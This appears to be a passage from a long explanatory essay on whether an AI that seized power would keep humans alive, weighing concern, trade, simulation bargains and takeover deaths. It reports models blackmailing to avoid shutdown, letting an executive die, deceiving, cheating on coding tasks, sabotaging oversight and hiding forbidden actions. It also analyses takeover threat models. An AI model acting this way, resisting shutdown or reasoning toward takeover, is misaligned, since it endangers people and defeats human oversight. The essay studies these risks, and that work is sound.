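Christiano thinks an AI's concern for people could be less precise than this and still spare them. He says that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help usually try something else. He also argues that an AI could work out that humans don't want it to kill them without a perfect theory of what they would want after long reflection. Soares replied that people can also agree to every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI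 might keep existing people alive and warp them to suit its preferences.

A different worry is that the AI would care about something people happen to provide, and then find a better source. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an AI that valued simplicity to love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, examines this hope using an AI that values symmetry:

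1. Humans are roughly symmetrical, and they make symmetrical things such as car wheels. But an AI could rearrange the same atoms into objects that are more symmetrical, or into factories that make such objects more efficiently.
2. Suppose its idea of symmetry is so unusual that humans score very highly. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so it could do better by cloning the best specimen or engineering new ones.
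3. Free and healthy people take up more room than the AI needs to give them. It would get more symmetry for its resources by storing them cheaply.

Chickens have been through something like the last two steps. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred faster layers and heavier birds, some of which can no longer walk, and kept them in whatever conditions cost least. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about the chickens themselves.

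The same argument applies to an AI that values truth or beauty, and it is convincing whenever people are only a means to the AI's goal. It doesn't apply to an AI that cares about the particular people who already exist, because a substitute would not satisfy it. Christiano says that humans have a little of this concern even for cows, because they not only like having cows around but also care slightly about whether actual cows get what they want. The quality of the substitute also matters, because if an AI replaced everyone with a farm of cloned humans, everyone alive today would be dead but humanity would not be extinct.

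Faint preferences could also work against people. The reader with the peaches pointed out that if a small motive is enough to make an AI save Earth, the AI might equally have a small motive to make Earth as beautiful as possible or restore its ecosystems, and get rid of the humans in the process. Greenblatt answers that an AI could destroy or remake Earth and still keep the people somewhere else, using few resources.

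### Impatience, rivals and neglect

Greenblatt lists three conditions under which an AI could care slightly about people and still let them die. He thinks there is about a 20% chance overall that these conditions make slight concern insufficient.

The AI might be impatient, whereas the table of delays assumes that it values getting a star later just as much as getting it now. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% a year, so that anything it gets a year late is worth 1% less. Delaying all its plans by a month would then reduce their value by about 1 part in 1,200, which is roughly 55 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. To accept that delay for people's sake, it would have to be willing to give up roughly a thousandth of its resources for them, and a billionth would be far too little. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, a month's delay would reduce the plans' value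 by 1 part in a million.

This condition seems the most dangerous of the three, because a little impatience is enough to change the answer. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a distant future, especially if taking over is slow, and might be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

The second condition is that several AIs are racing one another and can't coordinate, so an AI that pauses even briefly loses ground to its rivals. If each AI's industry doubles once a year, an AI that pauses for a month to protect people ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that doesn't. If industry doubles every week, the same pause leaves it at about a twentieth of the rival's size. Over many rounds, competition could also favour AIs that never cared about people, so that even a widespread slight concern would disappear.

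The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause or to contribute to the shelters, so that each again gives up very little. This condition therefore depends on whether AIs capable of taking over the world could make and enforce such an agreement. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, competition is less of a threat, and people's survival depends more on whether that one AI cares about them.

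An AI that has not yet secured its power has a similar problem even without a race. If killing people raised its chance of keeping control by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about 1% of everything it stood to gain, which is ten million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt therefore doubts that extremely small amounts of concern would do much to reduce deaths during the takeover, so such concern would matter mainly after the AI has won.

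The last condition is that the AI never gets around to sparing people. Humans and their organisations are very bad at carrying out low-priority tasks that take few resources but have little to do with their main work, because somebody has to notice the task, plan it and see it through. Many people would be mildly pleased if the ants outside were well fed, but never feed them. Greenblatt thinks an AI might be irrational in this way, make a mistake, or have limited attention for small sources of value. But he thinks it unlikely that AIs would understand that they slightly wanted people to live and then fail to act on it, since an AI already running a vast industrial expansion might be better able than any human organisation to take on one more small job.

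## Whether trained AI systems would keep any concern for people

The most capable AI systems today are large language models, and they get their attitudes from training. A developer first trains the model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people (pretraining), and then adjusts it with selected examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning. Developers don't directly set how much a model values human survival, so researchers have to infer this from what the model chooses and does.

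A trained AI might have no concern for people, have a slight or distorted concern for them, or be actively hostile.

### No concern

The results that look most like indifference to people come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and put them in situations such as an impending shutdown. Some models blackmailed an employee to prevent the shutdown. In the most extreme version, an executive who planned to replace the AI was stuck in a server room. An alarm had called for help, and the AI could cancel the call. Most of the models were willing to cancel it, though the researchers stressed how contrived the situation was.

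Letting someone die in that test does not establish indifference. Let $G$ be what an AI gains from a harmful act, $H$ the harm to people, and $w$ the weight it gives that harm. It goes ahead if

$$G > wH$$

An indifferent AI has $w=0$ and would let people die for any gain, however small. In the server room, $G$ was very large because the AI stood to lose its existence and its assigned goal, while $H$ was one death. After a takeover, $G$ might be a billionth of the AI's resources and $H$ eight billion deaths. The same $w$ could be too small to save the executive and still large enough to save humanity. A test for indifference would have to offer the model almost nothing in return for letting someone die.

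The models' written reasoning also suggests that they had some concern for people, but that something else outweighed it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage in which a model calls blackmail an ethical grey area, then decides to go ahead because a shutdown would stop it from serving American interests, its assigned goal. The model expresses no hatred of anyone. But a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choice, and this kind of evidence is getting weaker. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

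Newer models do better on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail test and one about corporate espionage. Every model refused to commit espionage, and the less clear answers about blackmail were mostly refusals cut off by a length limit. Newer models may simply recognise scenarios that have been public for a year, and the study recommends harder, less public ones.

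*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two simulated agents in a world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini never attacked. This is very weak evidence about regard for human life, because the victim was another program and the reported averages and spreads suggest only six trials per condition.

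### Slight or distorted concern

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them pick one of each pair. They looked for a single scale of value, or utility, that would reproduce each model's choices. Such a scale fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, in under 1% of the cases sampled.

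To compare lives, they varied the number $N$ of each good $X$ and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

When a model assigns equal utility to quantities of two different goods, those quantities give an exchange rate between them. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though it might answer that it has no such preferences if asked directly.

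These are disturbing values, but they are not indifference, because the model gives everyone some weight. The logarithm also has an odd consequence. Dividing the number of people by a thousand always loses the same amount of utility, so a fall from 8 billion people to 8 million would be as bad as a fall from 8 million to 8,000. An AI that really valued people this way might accept billions of deaths and still go to some trouble to keep the last few thousand alive. (The curve has no value at zero, so it can't put a price on extinction itself.)

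The same study also tested impatience, which could make an AI's slight concern for people too weak to protect them. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and more money later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's do. The value it placed on money fell steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. This pattern leaves more weight on the distant future, but a pause to protect people would come in the first months, where the curve is steepest.

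*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable these values are by putting similar choices to five models as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad order of categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, including lives, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. Choices about harm and self-preservation were among the less stable ones. A shift of that size matters a great deal for working out which nationality a model favours, but much less for extinction, because the concern needed to prevent it may be as low as a billionth.

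A more serious problem is that the rankings may not motivate the models to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences over outcomes, many of them numbers of lives saved. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since adding a plea about the importance of the competition produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

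The models did write worse essays when winning would fund a harmful cause, and judges preferred these to essays with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The models' behaviour responded to harm, probably because developers had trained them to avoid it, but not to their own ranking of whose lives mattered. Essay quality is a narrow measure, and a system that plans over months might act on its preferences more consistently. Still, an AI spares people only if its concern affects what it does, and on this test the concern that models express in forced choices did not affect how well they wrote.

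### Active hostility

The best evidence that training can produce hostility began with an accidental finding. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes said that it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their headline rate of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

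Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy they had fine-tuned on secure code. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The copy fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

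GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently. These were the two largest chat models in the set, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Susceptibility rose with size across the whole set, which is a bad sign for more capable systems, though 13 models are not many to extrapolate from. The misalignment also appeared late in training, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer watching for it could often stop in time.

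Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger for misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, and earlier training on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries so little information that the misalignment probably came from something already in the model.

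Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked similar features in four open models to web text about villains and domination.

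Researchers disagree about whether the model really becomes a different character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The farther away a prompt was, the less evil the answer (an average correlation of −0.73). Telling a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. If they are right, hostility from a training accident fades as situations become less like the training data, and a takeover would be very unlike training examples such as requests for medical advice. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

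A model that answers ordinary questions with threats would also fail its developer's first tests, so a hostile AI that took over would probably have hidden its hostility, which these models did not do. Hostility does not always mean wanting people dead. Misaligned models in *Alignment Pretraining* recommended absolute censorship and strict gender roles, which are policies a tyrant would impose on living subjects. Models that talk about killing humans support the extinction claim more directly, but a system that had learned villainy from stories might be at least as likely to rule people as to kill them all.

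### Whether good training carries over

If the effects of bad training can spread to unrelated situations, the effects of good training might too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think the Claude 4 models blackmailed people mainly because their safety training was almost entirely chat and included no practice at using software tools. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, when tempted, blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

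| Extra training | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as many | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Surprisingly, a dataset of this kind worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% without a final step that rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

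By contrast, training on imitations of the test did little to improve behavior outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmails, but it misbehaves far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action.

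Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one model scored about the same on realistic tests whether it had trained on documents about aligned AI or about misaligned AI. Anthropic had more success with documents that discuss the values a model should have. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen first. Lindsey concluded in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

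The researchers didn't test any of these methods on a change as large as going from human supervision to unlimited power. Going from giving advice to handling a fictional company's email is a much smaller step. But poor generalisation wouldn't necessarily make a system indifferent to people. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training doesn't generalise, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Human writing is full of concern for people, but also of villains, so the model could fall back on a confused mixture of the two, unless later training on other tasks had replaced it.

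### The selection problem

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human. But the researcher remains very worried about future systems. These views are compatible partly because an AI that took over might be much worse than the models people test today. Developers try hard to prevent a takeover, so a takeover would itself be evidence that their training had failed.

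The size of this effect depends on how strongly a lack of concern makes takeover more likely. Let $C$ mean that an AI has enough concern to spare people, and $T$ that it takes over. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(\text{not }C\mid T)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(T\mid\text{not }C)}$$

The table applies this to two invented starting points.

| How much likelier an AI without concern is to take over | Chance of concern after a takeover, if 90% of AIs have it | If 99% have it |
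|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% | 99% |
| 3 times | 75% | 97% |
| 9 times | 50% | 92% |
| 100 times | 8% | 50% |

The usual reply is that a takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI obedient, not that they failed to give it any regard for life. An AI with excellent values could still seize power if it thought it would run the world better than people do. A willingness to accept human control would have stopped it, but developers could fail to instil that while succeeding with its other values. In that case the true ratio would be near the top of the table.

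There is some evidence that AI systems can become disobedient without becoming malicious. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more opposed to changes in their own values, which is a form of disobedience, but they also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force.

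Emergent misalignment points the other way. A small amount of bad training made models more deceptive, more power-hungry and more violent, which suggests that these traits tend to occur together. If they do, an AI disobedient enough to take over would be less likely than average to care about people. A ratio of one therefore seems too optimistic, but a ratio of 100 would require disobedience and indifference to people to be much more strongly linked than the coding result suggests.

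The ratio also depends on how hard it is to prevent takeovers. If nearly every powerful AI would take over, including most of those that care about people, then a takeover is weak evidence about whether that AI cares about them. If takeovers are rare, an AI that manages one is more likely to be an extreme case. The selection problem is therefore worst for people who are optimistic about training in general. Pessimists can mostly ignore it because they already expect AIs to have little concern for people.

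Future training may also differ from today's. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks, and that ordinary safety training may not keep up. A system trained mostly on such tasks could have less regard for people than the models in these experiments, even if it were less hostile than a fictional villain.

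## Trade, dependence and outside parties as reasons to keep people alive

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because they were useful to it, or because someone else would give it something in return. These reasons don't depend on the values the AI learns in training, so they matter most to anyone who expects a rogue AI to be completely indifferent to people.

### Needing people's work

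People run the power stations, mines and chip factories that AI systems depend on. An AI that killed everyone before it could replace them would stop working when the electricity failed, so it would have a strong reason to wait.

A rogue AI would not have to depend on human workers forever. The world has roughly 5 million industrial robots and 3.5 billion workers. If one robot could replace one worker, the number of robots would need to double nine or ten times, which would take about ten years at the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect at first. The wait could be much shorter because the AI wouldn't need to replace waiters, teachers or anyone else whose work only serves other people. For the same reason, dependence protects only some people, so while it lasts it prevents extinction but not mass death.

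In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that people are still better than AI at physical tasks such as folding laundry. They don't expect this general advantage to last very long.

### Comparative advantage

Trade could continue after the AI no longer needed anyone. Economists have long known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. What matters is how much of one good each party gives up to make another, and the party that gives up less has a comparative advantage. Suppose that an AI system and a person can each spend an hour on designs or on repairs to computers:

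| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both designing and repairing, but in the time it takes to make one repair, it could produce ten designs. Suppose it instead gives the person three designs for each repair. The person makes two repairs in an hour and receives six designs, while an hour spent designing alone would have produced one. The AI gives up six designs for the two repairs, rather than the twenty it would have given up by making them itself.

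An AI has reason to keep people alive for their work only if something limits how much it can do itself. Otherwise it could copy itself and do all the work, including repairs. Salib and Goldstein think the limit might be computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, people are worth keeping because they don't need chips. But if energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, and the AI would do better to take the power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

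In the example, a person's hour of repairs saves the AI a fifth of an hour. If the land and energy that support the person could run more than a fifth of another AI system, the AI would gain by getting rid of the person. The comparison is worse for the person with realistic figures. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Tom Murphy's figures for solar power imply that panels on that much land would supply roughly 90 kilowatts, enough to run dozens of data-centre chips. An AI that had the chips to use that power would gain by keeping a person alive only if the person was worth more to it than all of those chips.

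Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but the price may not cover their food. The trade argument also assumes that both sides keep what they own. An AI that had taken over could seize the land first and then decide whether supporting people was the best use of it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

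### Why a thief might leave something behind

Even an AI that can take everything may prefer to take less. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper first posted in November 2025, applies economists' models of bandits and dictators to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson then weakens their position step by step:

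1. People can punish theft. If punishing the AI costs them less than the theft would, their threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc.
2. The AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival that steals less, so a patient AI takes only part of what they make.
3. One AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. If it is patient, it taxes people and leaves them enough that they keep producing.
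4. The AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so a patient AI pays them in advance to make more.

The third case is closest to a completed takeover. Let $S$ be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only a small amount $s$ in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets $T$ every year. Let $\delta$ be the value it places on something a year from now, as a fraction of the value of having it today. Taxation is at least as good as theft if

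$$\frac{T}{1-\delta}\geq S+\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\,(S-s)\geq S-T$$

For example, let $S$ be 100, $T$ be 40 and $s$ be 10. The AI then taxes people as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Future production deters theft because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. For the same reason, a patient AI that enslaved people would feed them, and would provide healthcare and education if these raised output.

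But theft in this model leaves people alive and producing a little, and the AI has no option to remove them and put robots in the zinc mines. Suppose robots would produce 60 a year. By seizing everything, the AI would get 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, which is better than a yearly tax of 40 however patient it is. Patience gave the AI a reason not to steal in the original model, but with robots available, a more patient AI gains more by replacing people.

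Thompson explains in a footnote that human output would stay valuable because of comparative advantage, so the result has the same problem with upkeep. If an AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests they could bribe it to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

The other cases have similar gaps. Rival AIs might give people somewhere to flee, but rivalry also gives each AI a reason to expand as fast as possible, which could make everywhere uninhabitable. People who produce only enough to live on have little zinc to steal, but they still occupy land. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. This holds in the model, but only while people produce more than whatever would replace them.

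### Ants and bees

A common argument against expecting AI to trade with us is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want and we could simply take it if they did, is broadly wrong. Ants could do many small jobs that people would happily pay for, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on terms. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would disappear. Grace accepts, however, that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk.

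Bees are a more hopeful comparison. People are far more powerful than bees, but they protect and breed them because bees pollinate crops. In 10,000 BC, it would have been reasonable to worry about what humans might do to bees, but wrong to expect extermination. However, people have this reason to protect bees only while nothing else pollinates as cheaply. An AI that could redesign living things or build small flying robots would be less likely to need bees.

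The example of ants shows that a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade, and beekeeping shows that the stronger side may even look after the weaker. But neither is a reason to think human work would remain worth the resources needed to keep people alive.

### Contracts before a takeover

Salib and Goldstein want trade to begin while people still have some power. Under current law, a company can shut down or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, which gives the AI a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

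| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be useless, since no court would remain to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In the paper's model, each trade earns both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

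In that calculation, distant trades are worth as much as immediate ones. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total would never exceed 3,000. The numbers are only illustrative, and a real economy could make billions of trades at once. A more basic problem is that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contracts make peace the better outcome for both sides, but each still has to trust the other to choose it.

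Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, for instance, and a review of research on countries found that about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. All of this evidence is about groups of humans, who could not replace each other with machines.

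Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which would run a real risk by attacking. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the same reasoning, that an AI might prefer a deal if it could try to seize power but couldn't be sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably may not need anything from people. Their proposal might therefore make a takeover less likely, but it does little to change what would happen after one.

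### Aliens as buyers

Even if people have nothing to offer an AI, somebody else might trade for them. An AI that spread through space could eventually meet aliens who wanted living humans, out of kindness or curiosity. This would be ordinary trade, but it depends on aliens nobody knows anything about. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save and sell people's brain-states.

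An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens would probably have to wait tens of millions of years. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because they would already have reached Earth if they were more common. Even if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. Storing brain scans for that long would be far easier than keeping a population alive, so the prospect of a sale is a better reason to record people than to spare them. If only recordings survived, humans would be extinct. The buyers might also alter the people they revived to suit their own tastes.

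### A test inside a simulation

An AI that appears to have taken over might wonder whether its world is real. Matolcsi's post sets out how people could exploit this doubt. Suppose that humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe. It could then do the following:

1. Run many simulations of civilizations about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
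2. Watch what each AI does after it takes over its simulated world.
3. Give the AI ten real planets if it spares people and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. Give it at most a computer to run on if it does anything else.

An AI that took over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let $p$ be the probability that it is. By sparing people it gains ten planets if the world is simulated and loses one if the world is real, so sparing them is worthwhile if

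$$10p>1-p$$

That is true whenever $p$ is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks $p$ would be much higher, because future humans could run as many simulations as they needed. If sparing people also delayed the AI's expansion, future humans would have to give the AI more in return. But Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, even if aliens were claiming territory in the meantime.

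Matolcsi would give the full ten planets only to an AI that left people alone. An AI would get two if it left only a small population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran them as uploads. Versions of this idea go back to at least 2007. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addressed a future AI directly and listed reasons not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi also hopes that an AI will read the post and take it as evidence that some humans really would give the planets.

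An AI that weighs only the consequences of its actions could accept the offer, much as a person buys insurance, so the argument doesn't require an unusual decision theory. But the AI would have to assign a probability to being in a simulation, which philosophers disagree about how to do, and guess what the simulators want. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might ignore the idea, might imagine too many other kinds of simulator, or might want something so objectionable that humans would refuse to provide it. The offer would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because being first to control the universe is worth far more than ten planets.

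The researcher Lucius Bushnaq commented that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which young AIs went unpunished for killing people. He argued that if the AI had always been far more likely to win than humanity, it would have the resources to run far more simulations than humans could. Matolcsi replied that the reward takes most of the resources, and that few AIs would offer more than humans who were willing to give up several planets to save one.

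Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, doubted that anyone alive today can commit their future self to pay. Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend all their adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi agreed that such promises can't be binding, but said that a child who vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of that wealth would usually keep the vow. He said the plan requires no more than this of future humans.

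### Bargains between agents who never meet

Wei Dai's objection is serious because the survivors would gain nothing for themselves by carrying out the plan. They would already be safe, and the people they hoped to save would live in a world they could never reach. Matolcsi describes the plan as a form of acausal trade, a bargain between agents who can't communicate or affect each other but can predict what the other will do.

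In one hypothetical world humanity wins, and in another an AI that wants paperclips wins. The humans fill ten planets with paperclips, but only if the AI would leave people one planet in the world it controls. The AI predicts this policy and therefore spares the people in its world. Both sides get more of what they want without communicating.

This bargain makes no sense under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, because sparing people in one world can't cause anyone to make paperclips in another. It requires a theory that also considers what an agent's choice implies about the choices of those who predict or resemble it. Such theories exist, but philosophers have not agreed on one, and nobody has shown that an advanced AI would adopt any of them. Matolcsi wants to run actual simulations partly because the first AI to take over might follow causal decision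 theory.

Soares thinks that the simulations add nothing for an AI that cares about the whole universe, and that what matters is whether the survivors would have enough to trade. He considers this under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches. Humanity might survive in some branches and offer resources to the AIs that won in others in exchange for sparing people there. But a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean that people survive in 20% of branches, because the result may already be almost fixed, even though nobody knows which way. If survival required 75 quantum coin flips to go the right way, people would survive in only one branch in $2^{75}$, or about $4\times10^{22}$. That is more than Ord's minimum of $10^{21}$ stars within reach, so even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they couldn't buy a single star for the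 people in each of the other branches.

Matolcsi replied that if the odds were nearly fixed, Soares's work on AI safety could hardly change them, and he might do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Soares agreed that survivors are more common in branches that split off decades earlier, but argued that they would be less closely related to us, with a vast number of doomed civilizations they could help and less reason to choose ours. They would also face competing bids, since an AI in another branch might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples.

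After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his objection that simulators would waste nearly all their effort on AIs unlike any real one. He also conceded that the share of aliens who would rescue people because of such a bargain, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. He still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to aliens and that the result would more likely be strange than pleasant.

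Christiano is more optimistic about a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. An agent that follows it treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose, so it has a reason to respect values that many of them share. Christiano thinks this would make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to evolved civilizations. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

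Matolcsi calls the argument a strong case against being more than 80% confident that AI would kill literally everyone. It is a reason to be less certain, because the AI would lose so little by sparing people that even a small chance of getting something in return could matter. But neither acausal bargains nor the simulation plan is a safe basis for expecting people to survive, because the bargains depend on a disputed decision theory and the plan depends on the AI's guess about whether it is in a simulation.

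## Deaths during a takeover, and whether everyone could be killed

Most reasons an AI might have to spare people apply only after it has taken over. Before then, it might kill people to gain or keep power, and slight concern for them would do little to stop it. Greenblatt counts these deaths separately from those that industrial expansion would later cause as a by-product.

### Killing to win

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. In his notes for Redwood Research, he expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. A very strong AI might control armies and communications before anyone could organise against it. A weaker one might have to threaten people into backing down and, as Christiano points out, carry out some of the threats.

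Other considerations suggest fewer deaths. Human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, a comparison that Greenblatt found moderately persuasive. An AI might also want human allies for a while, and until it has enough robots, it would need people to keep the electricity on. A weak AI therefore has the strongest motive to kill on a large scale, but it also has the greatest need to keep some people alive. A much stronger AI could take over with few deaths and still kill everyone afterwards, so the number of people who die in a takeover is a poor guide to whether the rest will survive.

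Failed attempts can kill people too, and several AIs might fail before one succeeds. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death. If there were 20, and each independently had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Greenblatt adds that precautions could prevent some of these deaths even if they didn't stop a takeover in the long run.

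### War between AIs

Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die is in a war between powerful AIs. An AI at war has reason to seize the farmland and energy that keep people alive before a rival does. The fighting might also destroy people's power and water supplies.

War is wasteful for the AIs as well, since it destroys things that both sides want. If they agreed about who would probably win, they could divide the resources accordingly instead of fighting. Most human conflicts end without a war. But a settlement can fail if both sides overrate their own strength, or if neither trusts the other to keep its word. Nobody knows whether advanced AIs would handle these problems better than governments do. The danger is greatest if several AIs are closely matched, which Soares doesn't expect.

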